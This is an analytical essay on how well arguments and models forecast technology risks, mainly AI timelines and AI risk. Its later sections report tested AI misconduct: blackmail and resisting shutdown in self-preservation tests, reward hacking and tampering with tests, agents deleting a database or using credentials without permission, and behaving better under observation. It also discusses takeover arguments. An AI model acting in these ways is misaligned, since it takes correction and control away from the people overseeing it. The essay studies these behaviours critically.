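Widening the range also can't help if the model's calculations contribute little to the result. In 1981 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, in Austria, published world energy scenarios based on a set of computer models. *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* found that several of the main results were inputs that had passed through the models unchanged. Small changes to other inputs also greatly changed the projected energy supply. These results were largely opinions expressed as numbers, like Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk.

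### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone, but people often judge them to be when the two make a good story. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed this in a series of experiments.

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second estimate was more than three times as high, although the second event can't happen without the first. The forecasters also gave a higher probability to a 30% fall in American oil consumption when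 the question included a dramatic rise in prices (0.36%) than when it mentioned only the fall (0.22%).

People make this mistake even when they see both options side by side. Tversky and Kahneman asked doctors to rank patients' symptoms by likelihood, including those of a woman with a blood clot in her lungs. On average, 91% of them ranked the combination of a typical symptom and a rare one as more likely than the rare one alone. The forecasters are easier to defend, because each of them saw only one version and so didn't contradict themselves, and the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a crisis that the first had overlooked.

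The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors disappear when people are asked about frequencies, such as how many patients out of 100 will have each symptom. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, is somewhat sympathetic to Gigerenzer's approach but less so to his attempt to overturn Kahneman and Tversky's findings. Asking about frequencies is good advice for a doctor, but it is harder to apply to a technology that will arrive only once.

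Detail is a serious problem for verbal warnings, because adding it makes a scenario more convincing but less probable. If a disaster requires five steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, its chance is only about one in three. *Burdensome Details*, by the AI-risk writer Yudkowsky, makes this point about futurists in general.

Scenarios can also make a technology look safer than it is. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people who reason from scenarios give too much weight to a plan succeeding through a series of likely steps, and too little to all the separate ways it could fail. A plan that can fail in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance, has about a 40% chance of failing, even though no single story about failure would sound very likely. Before Three Mile Island, reactor engineers similarly concentrated on one dramatic pipe break. Scenarios are good for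 finding dangers and showing that something could happen, but they are a poor way to estimate how likely it is.

### What is a "serious possibility"?

In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked his colleagues, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they had not noticed.

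Vague words also make it impossible to tell who was right. Since there was no attack, an analyst who had written down 20% would have a Brier score of 0.04, and one who had written 80% would have 0.64, but both could say that "a serious possibility" had been fair. Kent wanted analysts to state odds and complained that they were reluctant. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, this reluctance has largely persisted. Some climate scientists also resisted stating odds, even after people had read their imprecise forecasts as more confident than they were.

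Experts may reasonably worry that a number will look more exact than their knowledge is. But people still have to decide what to do, and doing nothing is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that in this situation there is no alternative to rough probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. A range such as "between 10% and 40%" is also imprecise, but other people can disagree with it.

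### Garfinkel's case against abstract arguments

An argument can also be vague about what it predicts. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made this complaint about warnings that AI poses an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Garfinkel supported the field, but in his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* he said that most of the published case came from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Yudkowsky's essays, and that hardly anyone had criticised it in detail.

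The classic argument starts from an AI system far more capable than people. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so for most possible goals, such a system would do best by taking control from humans. In the standard example, a factory owner tells the system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns all the world's resources into paperclips.

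Garfinkel's first objection is that counting possible designs doesn't predict which one people will build. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he compared this kind of counting to predicting that aeroplanes will fly with their windows open. If a plane has 100 windows, each open or shut, only one of about $10^{30}$ combinations has them all shut, yet engineers reliably choose that one. To predict a design, one has to know what the process that produces it selects for.

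Garfinkel is right that the count proves very little by itself. But the example only shows that people can hit a tiny target when they can check whether they have hit it. An engineer can see an open window, and a trained AI system's goal is much harder to see. Whether AI developers can hit their target depends on how they train and test their systems, and Garfinkel agreed that this was the right question to ask.

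His second objection is that the argument depends on loose concepts, such as "goals", "general intelligence" and "optimisation power", which can hide a mistake for a very long time. He gave Zeno's paradox as a comparison. In the fifth century BC, Zeno argued that nobody can cross a room, because they must first go half the way, then half of what remains, and so on through infinitely many steps. The mistake is to assume that infinitely many steps must take forever. If the first half takes half a minute, the next quarter takes a quarter of a minute, and the total is

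$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{8}+\dots = 1 \text{ minute}.$$

For more than 2,000 years, people could tell that Zeno's argument against motion was wrong because they had crossed rooms, but they struggled to say exactly where it failed. Mathematicians didn't rigorously define the infinite sums involved until the 19th century. Nobody had a comparable test of the argument about highly capable AI, so a mistake in it could have been just as hard to find, and people had less evidence that one existed.

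Garfinkel also doubted that the toy examples resembled real AI research. They seemed to describe a system that becomes extremely capable before it receives a goal, whereas developers shape a system's behaviour while its abilities grow. Developers had also trained systems to do things that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising faces, so he saw no clear reason why human preferences should be uniquely hard to learn.

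One commenter on Garfinkel's talk said that the paperclip story was never meant to describe how people would build AI, and that a catastrophe was possible whether a system got its goal before or after its abilities. Another said that the argument doesn't require a system to misunderstand human values, only to have different ones. This answers the point about faces well, because a system can learn what people want without acting on it. A critic of the interview complained that some of the arguments Garfinkel attacked don't appear in Bostrom's book. Others thought he had taken the classic arguments too literally, and that newer ones kept their main premises and added evidence from machine learning.

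The strength of the last reply depends on the new evidence. Garfinkel had warned about "justification drift", in which a community stays equally worried while its reasons change, and he noticed some of this in himself. But people also change their reasons when they learn something, so drift justifies suspicion but doesn't prove the concern wrong.

Garfinkel suggested in later forum notes, posted as bgarfinkel, that people worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Suppose people initially give several dangers a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Good evidence would usually lower that figure, as climate models can for the risk that warming ends civilisation. Where nobody can get good evidence, the figure stays at 10%. AI might therefore top the list mainly because people can't study it well. Garfinkel didn't think this made the worry irrational, because the same lack of clarity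 makes it hard to rule the danger out.

The formula for flawed calculations shows what is at stake here. Suppose a verbal argument would make a catastrophe 90% likely if it were sound, but has only a 10% chance of being sound. If the risk is otherwise 1%, the total is

$$0.9\times 0.1 + 0.01\times 0.9 = 9.9\%.$$

An argument that is probably wrong can therefore still justify a lot of concern. But if it had only a one in 1,000 chance of being sound, the risk would be about 1.1%, barely higher than without the argument. Garfinkel is right that arguments built on loose concepts deserve less weight than well-tested models, but how much less depends on two numbers that can't be obtained from a model. He thought the published arguments were not decisive, but he also thought AI safety was among the most promising things to work on.

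### Six conditions that matter

Verbal arguments have done best when someone understood a mechanism or saw its first effects before there was enough data for a good model, as Lucy Deane did with asbestos. Models have done best when people knew the mechanism, measured what was driving it and kept checking the results, as with average global temperature. The table lists six situations in which forecasts have tended to fail. Because these situations often occur together and the cases are not a random sample, the table is a guide to likely weaknesses and not a tested theory.

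| Situation | Which kind of forecast suffers | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the whole mechanism | Models especially, because they leave out the unknown part | Ozone models lacked the reactions on ice clouds and missed the Antarctic hole |
| Nobody has measured the driving force | Models, because a wide range of guesses fits the data | The number of people infected with vCJD was unknown, and one forecast ran from 63 to 136,000 cases |
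| There are no data on comparable past cases | Fitted models and trend extrapolation, which have nothing reliable to learn from | Frey and Osborne's job model learned from opinions about 70 occupations |
| People can respond to the danger | Both, if the forecaster treats behaviour as fixed | Farmers raised their yields, and Ehrlich's famines did not come |
| Feedback is slow | Both, but verbal arguments more, because they often give no date or number to check | Officials have warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since the 1990s |
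| The harm has never happened before | Verbal arguments can overstate it, while models based on past frequencies can understate it | Biologists paused gene-splicing experiments in 1974, but routine gene cloning caused no known epidemic |

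## How have arguments and models done at forecasting AI so far?

Most of those six situations apply to AI forecasts, but by late 2026 enough forecasts had come due to give a partial record. Most people who gave numbers underestimated how fast AI would advance, though some famous predictions were too early. People who reasoned in words about how AI would behave, long before there was any data, described several faults that researchers now find in tests, but they were wrong about much of the setting.

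### Cotra's comparison with brains

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model of when AI would reach human level. She compared the computation needed to train such a system with the computation that developers would have. Nobody knew how much training would need, so she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain. Another counted all the computation that animals' nervous systems had done during evolution.

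If training takes $N$ operations, the largest training run so far took $C$, and the available amount grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$\frac{\ln(N/C)}{\ln g}.$$

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective computation (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year. If human-level AI needed a trillion times the roughly $10^{23}$ operations used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, it would take about 22 years to reach that level at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate. Cotra's own central date was in the 2050s, later than in this example, partly because she didn't expect spending to keep growing so fast.

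Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Correcting that number alone cuts the wait in the example from 22 years to 13. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than in the study because researchers could aim directly at such a simple test. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

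The structure of Cotra's model held up better than the date it forecast. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version by Tom Davidson, and its central date moved from 2043 to 2030. The strange guesses from biology mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled. But Cotra had entered several uncertain growth rates as single values, which made her range too narrow. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

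Two of Cotra's critics made verbal arguments. The blogger Nostalgebraist said that her elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, and called the algorithm estimate weak. Yudkowsky said that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first. He was right that the date was too late, but the reason was that existing methods worked faster than Cotra had assumed.

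Cotra's date in the 2050s can't be proven wrong yet, and AI still fell short of people at some ordinary office work in November 2026. That month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. But Cotra herself has abandoned the date. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation now implies superintelligence within a year.

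### Forecasters with scores

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 with 169 specialists and superforecasters. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across this question and three about tests of language models, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists gave 24.6%.

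The specialists' lead on AI may not mean that they understood technology better. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, and there their optimism made them less accurate. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both were less accurate than a rule that extended the current trend. People who scored well on these questions were about as worried about the long-term risks as people who scored badly.

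In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study of whether language models could help someone cause an epidemic. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and falling back to 0.4% with stronger safeguards. Most participants thought no model would reach that level before 2030, but when the institute's partners ran the test, a model that OpenAI had already released did so. Those participants were wrong by at least five years. The 1.5% estimate remains untested, and a single year without such an epidemic would be little evidence against it.

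The writer Benjamin Todd scored a more recent batch of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table gives some of his results.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
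| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress on both tests than most people did. He traces his errors to two causes. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, he misread low scores. On the kind of curve these tests follow, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score can need little more progress to reach a high one.

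Most of these items are tests with answers that a computer can check, where AI has improved fastest. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have much effect on total output or employment. Not everyone underestimated the test scores, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Those forecasters had expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected a year later. They underestimated the score on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 percentage points.

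Well-known individuals have often erred the other way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five bold predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general, just as Wildavsky's famous scares were weak evidence about warnings in general. Todd's fuller comparison found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

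### Extending the task-length trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model by the length of the tasks it can do. If a model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its 50% *time horizon* is one hour. In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Anyone extending the trend had to choose which part of it to extend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run but 135 days in 2025. The best model at the end of that year had a horizon of about five hours. Another year of growth would bring that to about 17 hours at the slower rate and about 33 at the faster one.

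In January 2026 Cotra's central forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 40 hours near the top of her range. Within weeks a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low. In November Faisal reported a horizon of about a working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). METR had changed its set of tasks by then, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the faster trend clearly gave the better forecast.

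Assuming even faster progress wasn't safe, though. Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but the actual horizon was much shorter.

The trend also describes only the kind of task METR uses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Using the trend to forecast when AI will take over research therefore requires a separate assumption about how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that require judgement.

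### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to "AI 2027"

One of the more successful forecasts was a story, Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in August 2021 as a year-by-year account of the near future. Language models at the time could not hold a conversation and often got single-digit sums wrong. The story described widely used chatbots, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars and a growing use of AI assistants. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years.

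Alexander was working with Kokotajlo at the time, so he wasn't a neutral judge, and he gave an impression rather than a score. Kokotajlo also got some things wrong. For example, he expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into hostile territories, which has not happened to anything like the degree he described. Still, he got many details right, even though each added detail makes a scenario much less likely to be right as a whole. People remember his story because it did well, and nobody has collected the other stories from 2021 for comparison.

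In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, lose control of the resulting AI. This time they attached a quantitative model, which forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that could do a researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

The simpler version of the model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, doubling in 4.5 months. The authors gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take

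$$4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{4.5}{0.1}=45\text{ months}$$

in total. As in Zeno's crossing of the room, infinitely many steps fit into a finite time, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that the date when the model's curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on AI's starting horizon. When a reader changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave mid-2026 as the single most likely date for a superhuman coder, though its median moved to 2035. Two AI 2027 forecasters also disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks and Eli Lifland thought ten years, but on this curve the two dates were only about six months apart.

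The authors preferred a second version, which began by estimating when AI scores on a set of research tasks would reach a ceiling. They had fitted a curve to the scores, but titotal found that the simulation didn't use this curve and instead used dates the authors had chosen by judgement. He then drew six defensible curves from the same data. Their forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

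Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found real mistakes, and paid him a $500 bounty. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model, and dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. But they maintained their main point, that it was better to estimate important influences by judgement when there was no data than to leave them out, and called their model the least bad one available. Others took positions in between. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal demanded too close a match with past data in places, and *The practical value of flawed models* accepts many of his criticisms but still defends using such a model.

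titotal had the better case about what the model added. By the test from the Shuttle example, a conclusion that survives a change from minutes to nanoseconds doesn't come from the measurements. It came mostly from the authors' judgement that progress would accelerate, and readers who took it for an extrapolation were giving it the wrong kind of credit. Events have also gone against the central curve. With Jurkovic's middle estimates it reached six-week tasks by mid-2026, but according to Todd the actual 80% horizon had only reached three hours in April.

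In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the speed in their AI 2027 scenario. By August, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, put it at 70–90%. Few published forecasts from early 2025 came closer. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning about $65 billion. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's leading AI projects, which had not happened.

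AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved later, then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model it replaced. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his own median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it.

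In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive forecast they had made with the new model three months earlier gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

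The original forecast may therefore turn out nearly right, even though the model supporting it was badly built and a better model contradicted it. The latest dates depend heavily on METR's estimate, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic had most of the key evidence removed from the published version. The scenario's superhuman coder isn't due until early 2027, so the dispute isn't settled yet.

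### Machines that pursue the wrong goal

Forecasts of how AI would behave began decades before anyone could test them. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people should be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want, because a fast machine might do irreversible damage before they could step in. He compared this danger to old tales in which magic grants a wish literally, with terrible results.

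Today's AI agents often show the first half of this problem. Developers train them to score well on tasks, and some have found ways to get the score without doing the task. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% at a larger set of software tasks. That October, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming problems with tests that no honest solution could pass. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the tests for about three-quarters of the problems in one group.

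Wiener's warning was very good for 1960. It would have looked wrong if trained machines had reliably done what people meant, and they haven't. But he gave no rate, and the gap between 30% and under 1% for a single model shows how little he could predict about any particular use from his argument.

Five years after Wiener, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He added that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. METR's estimate for Anthropic is early evidence that AI can speed up its own development, although people still direct that work. Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. Because he gave a date,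 this forecast could be checked, and it was wrong.

### Self-preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would all resist being switched off, protect their goals from changes and gather resources, because each of these helps with almost any goal. Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence*, adding that a system with bad goals might behave well while it was weak, since people would otherwise correct it, and turn on them once it was strong.

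Tests have produced the predicted behaviour. Anthropic's *system card* for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025, describes a test in which a fictional company planned to replace the model. The model had access to embarrassing information about the engineer responsible, and it attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers, and models from every developer behaved harmfully in at least some cases. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found that some models interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down.

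Why the models did this is less clear. Anthropic had built its scenario to leave few other options, and the model usually used milder means, such as pleading by email, when they were available. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined Palisade's test and suggested that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown came first, the models they tried complied, though Palisade found that some other models still resisted. Language models are also trained on many stories about machines that fight for survival and may be imitating them. The tests support Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction of this behaviour much more strongly than their explanation for it.

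Some AI agents have misbehaved in real work. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had found login details and used them without permission to finish a job. Both cases look more like an agent overstepping to complete a task than one trying to survive, so they fit Wiener's warning better than Omohundro's.

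Some evidence supports Bostrom's point about good behaviour under observation. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, reported that extra training had cut hidden rule-breaking by o3 from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained model also noted more often that it was probably being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

None of these results shows that a catastrophe will follow. A catastrophe would also require a system to misbehave seriously outside a test, avoid detection and be too capable for people to stop. Like the eroded O-rings that NASA found after Shuttle flights, the test results reveal a real fault that it would be foolish to ignore, but they don't give the probability of an accident.

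### What the early arguments got wrong

Omohundro opened his paper with a robot built to play chess. He wrote that unless its designers took special care, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines and copy itself. Chess programs have been far better than any human for about 20 years, and none has done any of these things. He was assuming a system that understands its own situation in the world, which a chess program doesn't, so playing chess well was the wrong example.

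He also expected a rational system to guard against "counterfeit utility", meaning a high score without the achievement it is supposed to measure. Agents that tamper with their tests do the opposite. A defender could say that training had taught them to pursue only the score, so it wasn't counterfeit to them. That may be true, but it makes the prediction hard to refute, because one can always infer afterwards a goal that fits what the system did.

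The expected sudden leap has not happened either. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a single AI could go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or hours. Bostrom also thought one project would probably gain a decisive lead. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that many projects would improve together and learn from each other. So far Hanson has been closer. AI ability has risen over years, in products that anyone can try, and several companies have stayed near the front. The AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models only about seven months behind the American leaders. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that the leap comes after AI takes over AI research, which it hasn't yet done. That reply is hard to refute because Yudkowsky gave no deadline, but he had not led people to expect a long period of gradual, widely shared progress before any leap.

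This gradual progress also made faults easier to find. Bostrom had worried about a system clever enough to hide its intentions until it was too late. The first models to blackmail or cheat were much less capable than the system he described, and often wrote out their reasons where researchers could read them. People have had years of warning from weak systems, though newer models may be better at hiding what they do.

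Many early writers also expected that getting a machine to understand what people want would be very hard. In Bostrom's example, a system told to make people smile paralyses their faces into grins. Language models rarely make this kind of mistake about an ordinary request. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, concluded from this that part of the problem had turned out easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had predicted. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand human wishes, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. Bostrom did write that a system might understand what its makers meant and pursue the literal goal anyway. But Barnett is right that much of the early writing dwelt on how hard human values are to specify, and that getting a machine to state them is now fairly easy.

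METR's tests of cheating showed the remaining difficulty. After o3 cheated on a task, the researchers asked it ten times whether it had acted in line with the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

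## How much weight should AI risk arguments without numbers get?

METR could catch o3 cheating because it had set the tasks and could check the results. Nobody can check in the same way whether a much more capable system would take control from people. The case that one might do so rests mostly on verbal arguments, and critics say governments should give these arguments little weight until somebody backs them with a quantitative model.

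### Cowen's challenge

*Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes at length from a 2023 interview on the podcast *EconTalk*, in which the economist Tyler Cowen criticized the lack of mathematical models of AI risk. He said people who fear climate change or COVID-19 can point to many models, which others can inspect and test against data. He had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and concluded that after 20 years of discussion "there isn't a single model done".

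Cowen also asked for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk was fairly high. *Where's the foom?* lists three papers that people offered him. One was "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith first shared in 2021. Carlsmith divided the danger into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

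| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, acts on its plans and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% |
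| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. All six were his own judgement. Someone who halved each would get about 0.08%, and no data show which estimate is closer to the truth.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) drew a larger causal map of the arguments, in which the probability of each event depends on the events before it. Anyone who disagrees about one step can change it and see how much the outcome changes. Cowen was therefore wrong that nobody had built a model, but he wanted one tested against data, and nobody had tested either model that way.

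One reader sent Cowen a simulation in which AI becomes safer at first, then rapidly more dangerous once it can deceive people better than they can oversee it. The reader says Cowen liked the simulation but didn't count it as evidence. Cowen was right not to, because the simulation only showed what followed from its maker's assumptions.

Another reader proposed a narrower model of how much each improvement in AI helps with the next. A program that optimises other programs can also optimise itself, but the gains soon fade. In the computer game Factorio, by contrast, mining machines dig up the material for more mining machines, so their number grows very quickly. If each round of improvement brings half the gain of the last, the total is only twice the first gain, but if each brings 10% more than the last, the total grows without limit. The reader also suggested a sensible check against history,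 which is that a model needs more work if it implies AI should have run out of control in 1982.

A third reader thought Cowen's demand was unreasonable. Ten million years ago, the reader argued, nobody could have fitted a curve to show that the descendants of apes would threaten giant ground sloths, which lived on another continent and could have crushed an ape. An observer would have had to speculate about weapons. The example shows that a danger can be real before there are any data on it, but the reader picked a case in which the danger came true, and the same observer could have speculated just as plausibly about many animals that never threatened a sloth.

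Cowen's comparison also overstates how much the other subjects rely on tested models. Scientists have tested climate models on average temperature, but not on whether warming could end civilisation. People rely mostly on judgement for that question, as they do for AI risk.

### Does not knowing mean it's safe?

Cowen's own forecast was verbal. He argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, because nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would lead to. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many and thought people should go ahead with AI.

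Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, that ignorance about an outcome is no reason to expect a good one. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would conclude that it was harmless just because they didn't know what it would do. Listing 99 peaceful reasons for the visit and one hostile one wouldn't make the chance of an attack 1%.

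People can choose the reference class that suits them, so base rates don't settle the question. Of about 100 major inventions since the start of farming, none has killed humanity. But Alexander counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced the one before it. The first list suggests a risk near 0% and the second near 100%. Even if the inventions were a fair comparison, the rule of three would allow a risk of up to 3% for the next one.

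Alexander is right about the fallacy, but his alternative, that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% chance, is weak. In his example, "the aliens will attack", "the aliens want to trade" and "the ship is empty" can't all have a 50% chance. His estimate that AI has a 33% chance of causing human extinction came from his judgement, as Carlsmith's numbers did.

### The case against the numbers

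Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to basing government action on any such estimate. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a probability can't serve as one unless somebody can show where it came from. They consider three possible sources.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different drivers might change the estimate by perhaps 20%. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

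A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Scientists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Comparisons with the human brain, like Cotra's, are about when capable AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

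That leaves subjective probabilities, which vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the specialists said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The organisers paid participants for persuading each other, but few changed their minds.

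Normally a forecaster's record would help people decide whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that it can't do so here. Suppose the true chances of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always states the true chance. The other does the same but never goes below a floor of $\varepsilon = 1\%$. They differ on only one event in 100, and the expected gap between their Brier scores is

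$$\int_0^{\varepsilon}(\varepsilon-p)^2\,dp=\frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}\approx 0.0000003.$$

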